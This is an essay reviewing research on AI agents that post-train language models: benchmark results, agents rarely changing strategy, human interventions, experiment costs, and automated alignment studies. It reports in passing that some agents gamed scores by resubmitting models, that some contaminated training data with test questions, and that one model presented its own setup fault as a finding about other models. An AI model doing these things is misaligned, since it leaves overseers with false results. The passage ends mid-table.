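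The main experiment by Gao and colleagues provides the best evidence on what a model's knowledge contributes. They turned research papers and existing evaluations into 281 PostTrainBench-style jobs and had frontier models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent had avoided known mistakes and measurably improved the model it was training, then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to imitate those sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 scored under the same conditions.

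A few hundred demonstrations are unlikely to have made the model much more intelligent in general, and what it learned closely follows what they covered. It is good at training models for grade-school maths, science questions and medical conversations, which were well represented. It is weak on AIME 2025, because attempts to improve models at difficult maths rarely succeeded and the filter removed the failures. On the Lite version, it closed 95% of the gap in function calling and none of it on AIME. In creative writing, it never learned to train on a larger model's answers, because none of the demonstrations did so. If it had become better at reasoning, it should have improved more evenly across tasks.

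Not all of this is knowledge about post-training. The model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 jobs before the fine-tuning and in all 28 afterwards, so it had also learned to write working scripts. In addition, the demonstrations came from more capable models and contain those models' good decisions as well as their experience.

Still, the gain of 17 points is as large as the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8. A developer could produce such a rise by training a model on jobs like these, without making it any better at solving unfamiliar problems. Such training might partly explain why Kimi's score rose from 10.3 to 32.0 between K2.5 and K3, though K3 is surely more capable in other ways too. The scores therefore show that agents have become much better at post-training without a recipe in the prompt, but a newer model may have learned much of the recipe during its own training.

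## AI agents given written experience

AI agents may be poor at post-training because they have read about it but done little of it. Mersad Abbasi discussed this in "What we learned from letting AI PostTrain AI", an April 2026 post for Thoughtful Lab, which helped build PostTrainBench. Lim and colleagues cite the post for the view that agents lack the practical experience to make good decisions about experiments. They tested the idea by giving an agent written experience.

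The agent did much better with the extra material, but this supports Abbasi less than it first appears to. Only part of the material was know-how about training, and the agent used it to refine its plan and hardly ever to replace it.

### Strategy and execution

Lim and colleagues divide every training run into a strategy, s, and an execution, x. The strategy is the training algorithm, the source of the data and the stages. The execution is everything else, including the learning rate, the formatting and the bug fixes. Let V* be the best score that any strategy could reach, and V*(s) the best that strategy s could reach if the agent executed it perfectly. If an agent keeps its original strategy s₁ throughout and its best score is V, then

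V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

The first bracket is the strategy-level gap and the second is the execution-level gap. Suppose the best possible score is 80, SFT alone can reach 60, and an agent that uses SFT gets 50. Of the 30-point total gap, a better learning rate or cleaner data can recover at most 10 points. To get the other 20, the agent has to do something other than SFT.

The equation is true by definition, since it only adds and subtracts V*(s₁), but its terms are hard to measure. Nobody knows the best score SFT could reach, so when an agent's scores stop rising, the agent may have exhausted its strategy or overlooked one setting. In one of Lim and colleagues' supplementary runs, an agent built on GLM-5.2 trained Qwen3-4B for AIME 2025, and its two trained versions solved 1 and 2 of the 30 problems. This looked like a failed strategy until the agent found that a configuration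 file was cutting off answers at 2,048 tokens. With the limit corrected, each version solved 7.

The line between strategy and execution is also debatable. Moving from full fine-tuning to LoRA counts as a new strategy, although Thinking Machines found that the two often perform equally well. Replacing one public dataset with another counts as execution, because Lim and colleagues label data only as curated, self-generated or mixed. Yet in the OpenThoughts experiments, the choice of source for code questions alone made a difference of up to 17 points. An agent could therefore make one of the most important decisions in a recipe without it counting as a change of strategy.

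### How seldom agents change course

Lim and colleagues applied these labels to 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found 5,111 training experiments, which came from only 900 of the runs. In the other third, the agents apparently never updated the model, so Lim and colleagues' description of agents as reliable executors seems generous.

They could compare 3,557 pairs of consecutive experiments. Only 74 pairs (2.1%) changed strategy. Of these, 35 changed the algorithm, 38 changed the kind of data and one changed the stages. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because they could identify where the data came from in only about 40% of the supervised experiments.

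| Scaffold | Usual starting strategy | Strategy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Full fine-tuning (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | LoRA or similar (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | Full fine-tuning (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |

Claude Code chose full fine-tuning more often than Codex CLI did on every benchmark and base model, so the starting strategy seems to depend on the agent rather than the task.

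This habit can hurt results. In a supplementary run, GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI completed 13 training runs to improve Qwen3-4B at grade-school maths. Its final choice of model scored 46.7% on 150 problems, compared with 50.7% for the base model. All 13 runs used some form of supervised fine-tuning.

Still, agents sometimes responded to failure. Claude Code changed strategy in about 11% of pairs on AIME and creative writing, where it was doing badly, and never on function calling, where it was already doing about as well as the official models. Switching isn't always right, however. A new algorithm needs a new script and several hours of training, out of a total budget of ten hours. Of the agents that switched from SFT to DPO for creative writing, one roughly doubled its model's win rate, from about 8% to 16.7%. For another, DPO's own measure of success rose while the quality of the writing, on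 a separate test, fell from 0.539 to 0.478. And 15 of the 35 changes of algorithm were returns to SFT. So the 2.1% shows that agents rarely switch, but doesn't establish how often they should have.

### A journal, a library and a second opinion

For the controlled test, Lim and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to train Qwen3-1.7B on three benchmarks. Each setting had three runs per benchmark, with ten hours on four A800 GPUs. The agent that received experience had three aids:

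- An experiment journal, where it recorded plans, results and lessons so that it could still find them hours later.
- A skill library. Lim and colleagues collected 908 documents, about 937,000 words, from the manuals, recipes and bug reports of open-source training software. They condensed these to a 60-page wiki, and then to skill files of about 1,200 words each.
- An evaluator, which was a second copy of the same agent. When asked, it tested a checkpoint, read the model's answers and sent back a diagnosis with suggestions.

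They also removed each aid in turn:

| Setting | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 | Average | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.44 | 0% |
| Agent alone | 64.7 | 32.0 | 3.3 | 33.34 | 48.6% |
| Agent with all three aids | 77.3 | 62.8 | 5.6 | 48.55 | 75.1% |
| Without the journal | 74.5 | 50.2 | 4.4 | 43.05 | 65.5% |
| Without the library | 73.1 | 54.5 | 3.3 | 43.64 | 66.6% |
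| Without the evaluator | 68.2 | 42.6 | 3.3 | 38.04 | 56.8% |
| Official model | 88.7 | 66.5 | 33.3 | 62.83 | 100% |

The last column comes from the averages:

gap closed = (average − 5.44) / (62.83 − 5.44)

For the agent alone, this is 27.90 / 57.39, or 48.6%. With all three aids it is 43.11 / 57.39, or 75.1%.

About two thirds of the improvement came from HumanEval, where the agent's score nearly doubled. AIME hardly affects the average of raw scores because every score on it is low. Giving each benchmark's gap equal weight, as PostTrainBench does, changes the figures to 41% and 65%, but the aids still add about the same amount.

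### How much of this was know-how

Only the library brought in experience from outside the run. The journal was the agent's own memory, and the evaluator was the same model taking a fresh look. Without the library, the agent still closed 66.6% of the gap, 8.5 percentage points less than with all three aids. Removing only the journal lowered the result by 9.6 points, and removing only the evaluator lowered it by 18.3.

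Those three figures add up to 36.4, but the whole package added only 26.5. If the difference isn't noise, each aid makes the others more useful. That is plausible, since a good diagnosis is more useful to an agent that has kept a record of what it tried. With the journal and the library but no evaluator, the agent did only 8.2 points better than it did alone. Lim and colleagues didn't test the library by itself, which would have been the cleanest test of what written know-how can do.

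Even the 8.5 points are uncertain. On HumanEval, removing the library lowered the score by 8.3 points, but scores varied by 6 or 7 points between runs of the same setting. With three runs each, the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The evaluator's effect on the same benchmark was 20.2 points, more than three times its standard error.

So feedback probably mattered more than the library. This is only weak evidence against Abbasi, because the library held a limited kind of experience. Lim and colleagues list skills covering known pitfalls, silent failures in reinforcement learning, data formats, monitoring, and how to write a new skill. All of them came from public documents, many of which were probably in Opus 4.6's training data. None covers which data is best for training or when SFT stops helping. A record of someone's failed experiments would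 have been more useful for those decisions than a manual.

The agent consulted the library 18 times per run on GSM8K, 20 times on HumanEval and 60 times on AIME, where the reading achieved very little. But it never added a skill of its own, although one of the files explained how. A new skill would have carried lessons into the next job, whereas a journal preserves them only for the rest of the current one. Agents may be bad at carrying lessons forward in general. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and reports little evidence that they learn from experience.

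### Suggestions taken and refused

The experience stopped helping at the level of strategy. Lim and colleagues sorted the evaluator's suggestions from one run per benchmark. The agent adopted all 22 execution-level suggestions, such as changes to hyperparameters or output format, but none of the 21 strategy-level ones.

The HumanEval run is the clearest case. In 11 of 14 evaluations, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the model's code worked. According to the journal, SFT had levelled off at 102 or 103 of the 164 problems, and the evaluator advised abandoning it. The agent wrote scripts for GRPO but never ran them, and instead trained 14 variants with SFT.

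Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it, so these 21 refusals aren't independent decisions. They are closer to three agents each repeatedly turning down the same one or two ideas.

The agent's refusals may not have lowered its score much, either. It solved 103 of 164 problems, or 62.8%. Another HumanEval run, which a person ordered to switch to reinforcement learning, also finished at 62.8%. The official model solves about 109 problems, only about six more.

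On AIME the evaluator gave the opposite advice. The agent was using GRPO alone, and the evaluator proposed a short SFT stage first, which the agent declined three times. The choice of GRPO was odd, since Claude Code usually begins with SFT. Several skills in the library dealt with reinforcement learning and may have influenced the choice, though another agent with the same aids used SFT on AIME. If the skills did influence it, written experience can change an agent's strategy before training begins, even though it didn't afterwards.

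### More thinking about the same plan

To check whether the agent simply needed to reason more, Lim and colleagues also plotted its scores against the number of tokens it had used. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half, and the last 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On HumanEval, the score rose 51.8 points in the first half and 9.8 in the second. On AIME, the agent solved one more problem with roughly 14 million additional tokens, a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that extra reasoning refines the agent's chosen plan but doesn't lead it to a different one.

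This is a weak test of trainer intelligence. Letting Opus 4.6 use more tokens gives it longer to think, which isn't the same as using a more capable model. Gains also shrink as any run approaches its limit, and on HumanEval the agent was already close to the official model.

Some of the 26.5 points in the main result may come from additional thinking and not from experience, because the agent with the aids used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Lim and colleagues could have checked this by making the unaided agent use as many tokens, with instructions to keep testing its model, but they report no such run.

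### One instruction in mid-run

Since neither experience nor reasoning made the agent switch, Lim and colleagues had people intervene.

Before training for AIME began, the agent proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. A human reviewer told it to use SFT only to teach the answer format and to use the rest of its budget for reinforcement learning. The agent agreed, found that the base model could already produce the format, and skipped SFT. So it could carry out a strategy it hadn't chosen, and even improve on it. But it still got stuck under the new plan. Its scores peaked early and then mostly fell to zero, while it adjusted the same few settings and repeated attempts that its own journal listed as failures.

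Intervening later worked better. For each benchmark, Lim and colleagues took one finished run with the three aids, went back to a point partway through, and started two new branches with the same remaining budget. In one branch they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, and in the other they told it to switch to a particular alternative, which on every benchmark was or included GRPO.

| What happened from the branch point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
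|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carried on | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| A request to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| An instruction to switch | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Telling the agent to switch from SFT raised its score by 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The gain on AIME was too small to be strong evidence. When told only to reconsider, the agent kept SFT every time. It did change from full fine-tuning to LoRA on AIME, but only because an earlier job was still occupying the GPUs.

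The 17.44-point gain was measured from an unusually poor run. That run reached 47.76% with all three aids, while other runs with the same aids averaged 77.3%. The instruction raised it to roughly the 64.7% that the agent averaged with no aids. On HumanEval, the instruction brought a below-average run up to the average for agents with the aids. Lim and colleagues also chose the branch points and the alternatives after they had seen how the runs ended, whereas a supervisor watching a live run wouldn't know that the next five hours would be wasted.

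The experiment shows that one sentence can rescue a stuck run, but not that the typical run would gain 17 points or that reinforcement learning is generally the better strategy.

### Is knowing when to switch know-how or intelligence?

Opus 4.6 served as both the evaluator and the agent that ignored the evaluator's advice. As evaluator, it concluded from the results that further SFT would not help much, and it recommended the usual next step. As agent, it had the same results and that advice but continued with SFT. The agent therefore had the relevant information, and the model was capable of reaching the right conclusion.

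One copy, the evaluator, looked at a checkpoint from outside, while the other, the main agent, had spent hours on SFT and had a context full of logs about it. Lim and colleagues suspect that recent details keep the agent from considering whether the plan is still worth the remaining time. The wording of the interventions also seems to matter. Only an instruction that named the alternative worked. The evaluator could only suggest the alternative, and the instruction to reconsider did not name one.

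One could call the missing skill know-how in Ryle's sense. The agent had the knowledge that one should stop when a method levels off, but not the skill to do it. Engineers often learn this skill by wasting a few weeks on a dead end. If agents can also learn it from experience, examples should help. Gao and colleagues trained a small model on successful sessions, and it does seem to have picked up its strategies from those sessions. Lim and colleagues propose training agents on branched runs, where one branch continues with a method and another switches, both from the same point and with the same budget. Comparing the scores shows which choice was better.

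The other view is that weighing sunk effort against an untried alternative is planning, which is part of intelligence. If so, more capable models should begin to switch to the alternative without being told. Lim and colleagues can't settle this because they ran the full test with only one model.

Lim and colleagues suggest that agents should have to choose explicitly between continuing and switching after every evaluation. The simplest version of this looks weak, because the agents in their study that had to reconsider all chose to continue. It might work better if the evaluator made a binding decision. Another option is to add a rule to the library that tells agents to switch to GRPO if three SFT runs in a row gain less than a point and a program can check the answers. If agents followed this one line of recipe know-how, much of what looks like a failure of judgement would turn out to be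 a gap in their instructions.

### Do newer agents have the same problem?

Opus 4.6 is several generations old. Lim and colleagues also tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but found them less reliable for the experiment because their scores varied widely or they contaminated the training data with test questions. Fable 5's best HumanEval run reached 54.3%, above Opus 4.6's unaided average of 32.0%. But one of its GSM8K runs ended at 2%, below the untrained model, and in an AIME run the agent spent roughly 72% of the time investigating slow training and only about 83 minutes on training and evaluation. These six preliminary runs provide little evidence about whether newer agents change strategy more readily.

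Evidence from other kinds of research suggests that the habit hasn't gone away. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. This resembles what Opus 4.6 did but is a milder failing, because a model that stops after one attempt may not know that anything is wrong, whereas Opus 4.6 had a journal full of evidence that something was.

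Newer models still make mistakes in execution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the previous round of these tests, models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its pilot experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models. The GLM-5.2 agent had hit a similar limit on AIME and recognised it as a fault in the setup. A one-line reminder to check for cut-off answers might have prevented GPT-6 Astra's mistake.

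Written experience helps less when the right strategy hasn't been invented yet. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of GPU time. This task was much harder than anything Lim and colleagues asked of their agent, which only had to try GRPO, a well-known method for which it had already written the script.

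## Whether an agent can learn the recipe by experiment

A capable agent with enough compute could gain experience the same way as the people who wrote the notes, by training models and seeing what happens. Know-how would then be scarce only until somebody paid for the experiments.

This is the main argument against the view that experience limits trainers, and it depends on four assumptions. Experiments have to be cheap enough to run in large numbers. Small runs have to predict the results of large ones, because nobody can afford a thousand full-size attempts. Improvement in a model has to be measurable, or the agent can't choose which results to build on. And the agent has to act on what it finds, which Lim and colleagues' agent rarely did when the results called for a new strategy.

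### Thirty minutes per idea

The strongest evidence for the argument comes from the misbehaviour experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, one at a time. These included deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

In each run, four helper agents first surveyed the literature and wrote up each method as a recipe with its settings. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would choose a method, describe it in a short paper, train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and share the score and code with the others. It would then start a new session with a file of what it had already tried. The agents were not allowed to train their models on a stronger model's answers.

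Chen and colleagues measured each kind of misbehaviour with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score, rather than to an official model's score, a method closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02)^(1/3), or 17%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

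The best methods closed from 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its goal instead of doing what the user wants). They also beat the untrained models on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best ideas from the 28 safety researchers. At their usual pace, that was about 20 trials. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance and the researchers closed 20%.

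The researchers couldn't revise their ideas, which was a serious handicap because any idea that fails on one benchmark gets a score of zero. For three of the seven kinds of misbehaviour they worked on, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result might have lowered the learning rate and tried again.

The best human idea and the best agent idea for reducing deception were very similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. If the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should still say so to a user who offers a tip for a different answer. The ideas differ mainly in refinements. For example, the agent's version sometimes puts a harmless formatting instruction where the pressure would be, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everything in that position.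 Someone who has watched an earlier version fail is more likely to think of this refinement.

Starting from a researcher's idea didn't help the agents. This fits the argument that agents can learn the recipe by experiment, because the starting point matters less when a trial takes only half an hour.

But the agents also drew on a survey of the literature. Without it, the share of the distance closed on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When agents couldn't read one another's results, the share fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain either drop. If both drops are real, the survey helped about as much as sharing results did.

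These agents were also more willing to change strategy than the one Lim and colleagues studied. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning once preference tuning scored better. Starting each trial in a fresh session may have helped, since the agent's context wasn't full of logs from the old method. Seeing when another agent had done better with a different method may have helped too. But these agents used Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.6 that Lim and colleagues used, so the change of model may explain some of the difference.

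In the larger trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in the early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Chen and colleagues measured the results with Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents situations that might provoke misbehaviour and grades the replies. The best checkpoint scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

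This is impressive for a cheaper model working alone, but the 65% is probably somewhat inflated, since it was the best of many attempts and Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for the same audit. Sonnet 5 also started with a good part of the recipe, because Anthropic had already given the checkpoint some training on alignment data and the researchers had fixed the training method, so the agent chose only the examples.

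### What a thousand runs would cost

Trials were so cheap in the small-model experiment that the agents cost more than the GPUs. Each agent used about $4 of model time per hour, so five agents cost up to $960 over 48 hours. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, training 150 models for half an hour each adds $225, not counting the tests.

The following cost estimates for larger experiments assume that every type of GPU costs $3 an hour, that no run fails, and that testing and the agent itself are free. The GPU-hours come from projects described in earlier sections.

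| Type of run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 1,000 runs | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing one kind of misbehaviour in a small model | 0.5 | 500 | $1,500 |
| A PostTrainBench job | 10 | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| An OpenThoughts-Agent fine-tuning run | 160 | 160,000 | $480,000 |
| A check of one ingredient in ScaleRL | 16,000 | 16 million | $48 million |
| DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning | 147,000 | 147 million | $441 million |

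The most expensive run costs almost 300,000 times as much as the cheapest. A single GPU could repeat the cheapest run a thousand times in three weeks, while a thousand runs like R1's would keep 10,000 GPUs busy for about 20 months. R1 is nearly two years old. If a leading laboratory's run now takes ten times as much compute, which is only a guess, a thousand such runs would cost $4.4 billion.

Trainers try most ideas on small models and scale up only the promising ones. If the three most expensive types of run followed Tülu 3's split (80% on small models, 19% on medium and 1% on large), they would take 4.6 million GPU-hours and cost about $14 million, or 3% of the price of doing everything at full size.

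The value of knowing what not to try rises just as steeply. Skipping one pointless run saves $1.50 in the small-model experiment and $441,000 at the scale of R1. An inexperienced agent can afford almost any mistake in the small experiment, but at R1's scale a brief warning from an experienced colleague could save a great deal of money.

### From small runs to large ones

Small runs cut the cost from $441 million to $14 million only if they identify the right choices. Chen and colleagues' experiment is somewhat encouraging, because the best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But a method can keep working on a larger model even if its best settings have changed.

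Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, directly tested whether agents can learn to choose settings. They built a lookup table from more than a million GPU-hours of experiments, most of them run by other people. When an agent proposes a setting, the table returns the recorded result. They trained agents on the smaller experiments, then gave them one to five tries at choosing settings for larger ones. The settings covered model architecture, pretraining, GRPO and data mixtures.

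They measured success by regret:

regret = (best − found) / (best − worst)

If the best setting scores 80, the worst scores 40 and the agent finds one that scores 78, its regret is 2/40, or 0.05.

The trained agent, a model with only 4 billion parameters, had an average regret of 0.035. Before this training, the same model averaged 0.247, even though its prompt contained the best settings from smaller experiments. The trained agent also beat much stronger models such as GPT-5, which searched from scratch without this training and had regrets above 0.2.

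This supports both sides. The agent learned from experiments, and what it learned carried over to larger runs. But those experiments took a million GPU-hours, and once an agent has learned from them, its weights contain the kind of scarce know-how that a practised engineer has.

One case shows why copying the best small-scale setting isn't enough. The best learning rate was 1.95e-3 for a model with 268 million parameters and 6.9e-4 for one with 429 million. The new model had 536 million parameters, which called for a lower rate, but it would train on 20 billion tokens instead of 2 billion, which called for a higher one. The untrained agent based its choice only on the number of tokens and picked 5.5e-3, the highest rate available. The trained agent took both factors into account and picked 1.95e-3, though in this case the result was only 0.67% better than with the untrained agent's choice.

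Small runs can also be misleading about larger ones. In a stress test on GRPO settings, Guo and colleagues trained the agent only on experiments whose best setting was the worst one at the larger scale. The agent did worse, then recovered once they added experiments that were less misleading. A trainer facing a new kind of large run can't know beforehand whether its small experiments are misleading.

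The agent's jump in scale was also modest, from models of up to 3 billion parameters to 7 billion, or from 10 billion training tokens to 20 billion. R1's base model is almost a hundred times as large as a 7-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues found from their scaling curves that an option that looks worse in a short run can perform better in a long one.

### A recipe that changes during training

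*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent experiment with settings in the middle of a run. The agent starts GRPO with default settings, studies the training curves, and decides which saved checkpoint to continue from and what to change. Every 15 minutes, another agent compares each run with the best one so far and can stop it early. The attempts form a tree, and the path from the start to the best checkpoint is a recipe with several stages.

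On chemistry problems, the model's measured drift from its starting point jumped 16-fold in one stage, while its answers grew from about 1,630 to 2,278 tokens without getting better. The agent responded by making the penalty for drift five times as large, and the validation score rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. On questions about sheet music, the agent made training too cautious, and the score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It then reversed most of those changes, and the score rose to 83.0%. Both corrections look much like what an experienced engineer would do.

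To see whether such recipes carry over to other tasks, Fang and colleagues applied the schedule from the music task to three others, all with the model Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Base model | Fixed recipe tuned on other tasks | Best of 8 random settings | Schedule from the music task | Full search by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.2 | 42.6 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
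| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 45.3 | 47.2 |

Eight random trials beat the practitioners' fixed recipe on two of the three tasks. This suggests that, at this scale, a few random trials on the task itself can work better than experience with other tasks.

The borrowed schedule did better still on average, achieving about 85% of the full search's gain over the base model in one run instead of up to 16. On chemistry it beat the schedule that the agent had found for that task, though by less than a point. The music experiment thus produced know-how that saves thousands of GPU-hours on the next task. However, the schedule did poorly on biology papers, so a trainer who relied on it would sometimes get poor results.

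The tests probably made borrowing look easier than it usually is, because they used the same base model and 5,000 training examples each time. Fang and colleagues also found that the search helped models of every size they tried, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But they ran a new search for each model, so this doesn't show that a small model's schedule suits a large one. Each search on the 4-billion-parameter model took between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours, or $12,000 to $30,000 at the same assumed price.

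Fang and colleagues also gave the agent human-written descriptions of each measurement, so it didn't work out what the curves meant on its own. In a similar experiment, the average score fell from 61.5% to 49.5% when they hid every diagnostic signal except the reward. Someone who knows which measurements to watch can learn more from the same experiments, and here people supplied that knowledge.

### Improving several skills at once

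Most of these experiments had a narrow target, but a laboratory needs one model that is good at many things. Chen and colleagues checked that their methods preserved general ability, but their test was loose enough to allow drops of around ten points. The best methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in every case suggests that the methods do weaken instruction following.

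*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent five rounds to improve a model in maths, science, medicine, finance and code together. In each round, the agent searches the Hugging Face site for public datasets, selects up to 40,000 examples, trains the model by supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, and sees the model's scores in every area. Separate tests, which the agent never sees, determine the final result.

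Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best of the three agents. The table gives the change in points after its fifth round, averaged over three training runs.

| Base model | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.5 | −0.7 |
| Ministral-3-3B | −4.9 | +0.4 | +13.1 | +2.2 | +12.1 | +4.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

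After five rounds, two of the three models were slightly worse on average than before, and all three were worse at maths. Part of the large gain in medicine came from answer formatting, since the untrained Ministral model often didn't end its response with the letter of its answer.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best feedback scores instead of the last one raises the average gain from about 1 point to 2.3. On the same basis, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and an open-source agent with a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, an earlier round scored better than the last on the agent's own feedback. More experiments didn't reliably lead to a better model, even though the agent could see all its earlier scores and continue from any earlier checkpoint.

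The usual trade-offs between skills explain part of this. In 43 of 45 cases, the best round for an area wasn't the round with the best overall feedback. Accepting a single model for all five areas lowered scores by 2 points on average and by up to 6.9.

But the agents also learned little about the model they were training. Wang and colleagues compared the lists of datasets from different runs. When the same agent did two runs, 24% of the datasets on either list were on both, compared with 7% for two different agents. Giving an agent the same base model in both runs didn't increase the overlap, so each agent seems to have favoured certain datasets whatever model it was training. The agents also added fewer new datasets with each round.

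An agent that learned by experiment should have adapted its choices to the model. But five rounds is very few compared with the roughly 150 experiments for each kind of misbehaviour. The method was also fixed, so the agent couldn't try reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on public solutions may be a poor way to improve these models at maths. The results show that agents don't yet learn to balance skills quickly, but they don't rule out that agents could do so with a bigger budget and a free choice of method.

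The software around the model mattered here too. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in three scaffolds, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points, though each figure comes from one run.

### When there is no reliable score

An agent can only learn from an experiment if it can tell whether the result is good, and a score may not be enough for that. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported method, but an agent that resubmits a model this way isn't learning how to train models.

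*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents tried to raise a score used as a proxy for a broader aim. The agents often misunderstood the aim. Each run also left a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who read them often got the wrong idea of what had happened. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that work like this could convince researchers that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent tries to mislead them.

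Open-ended research may have no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a Princeton-led team (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used expert judgement instead. The team gave agents the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers, then asked the original authors to review what the agents wrote. The papers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use.

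The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. A crude experiment can make a good idea look bad, and the agent then has no reason to return to it.

The agents' own automated reviews had identified many of the problems that the experts later found. The agents added caveats to their papers and carried on, much as Lim and colleagues' agent ignored its evaluator. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed approach after that. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so that budget wasn't what limited them.

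Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team is known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and it recruited collaborators with other views partly for that reason. The group still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early conclusion. A reader of the essay added that different software around the model might fix some faults, such as poor budgeting.

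Research papers are also a harder test than most post-training, because a trainer usually has benchmarks, even if they cover only part of what users want. The nearest equivalent in post-training is judging whether a model has become more pleasant to talk to or more useful for a long project. Each of these judgements is slow, and people disagree about them.

An agent may still fail to discover a technique when it can measure its results accurately. The agents that Epoch AI asked to match SDPO could measure exactly how well their techniques worked, but none came close. People presumably discovered SDPO by experiment too, perhaps after many more attempts than the agents had, so the agents might have come closer with a larger budget.

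## Whether know-how can replace a more capable assistant

Once somebody has run the experiments, others can use the results without repeating them. A weaker AI agent with good notes on those experiments might do as well as a stronger agent without any. Testing this properly takes four scores, from a weaker and a stronger agent, each with and without the notes. Most studies report only two or three.

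### Experience built into the tools

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, report all four. They had noticed that agents with only a command line make mistakes an experienced engineer would avoid, such as using the wrong chat template. So they turned the way people run such projects into instructions and scripts, which guide the agent through each round of work:

- *Data.* The agent has to read the benchmark's evaluation script or chat template before it settles on a format. It then builds a dataset and checks it for duplicates, corrupted text and leaked test questions. If the check fails, the agent either rebuilds the dataset or looks for a different source.
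- *Training.* The agent has to use one particular training program and try a small run before a full one. It may use reinforcement learning only if recent results support it.
- *Evaluation.* The agent runs the real test, saves 15 randomly chosen answers for inspection, and decides whether each main kind of failure comes from the data, the training or the template.
- *Planning and logging.* The agent names the main problem, the change it will make and what would count as success, and afterwards records what happened.

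Yu and colleagues tested the system on PostTrainBench:

| Agent | Command line only | With AutoTrainess | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
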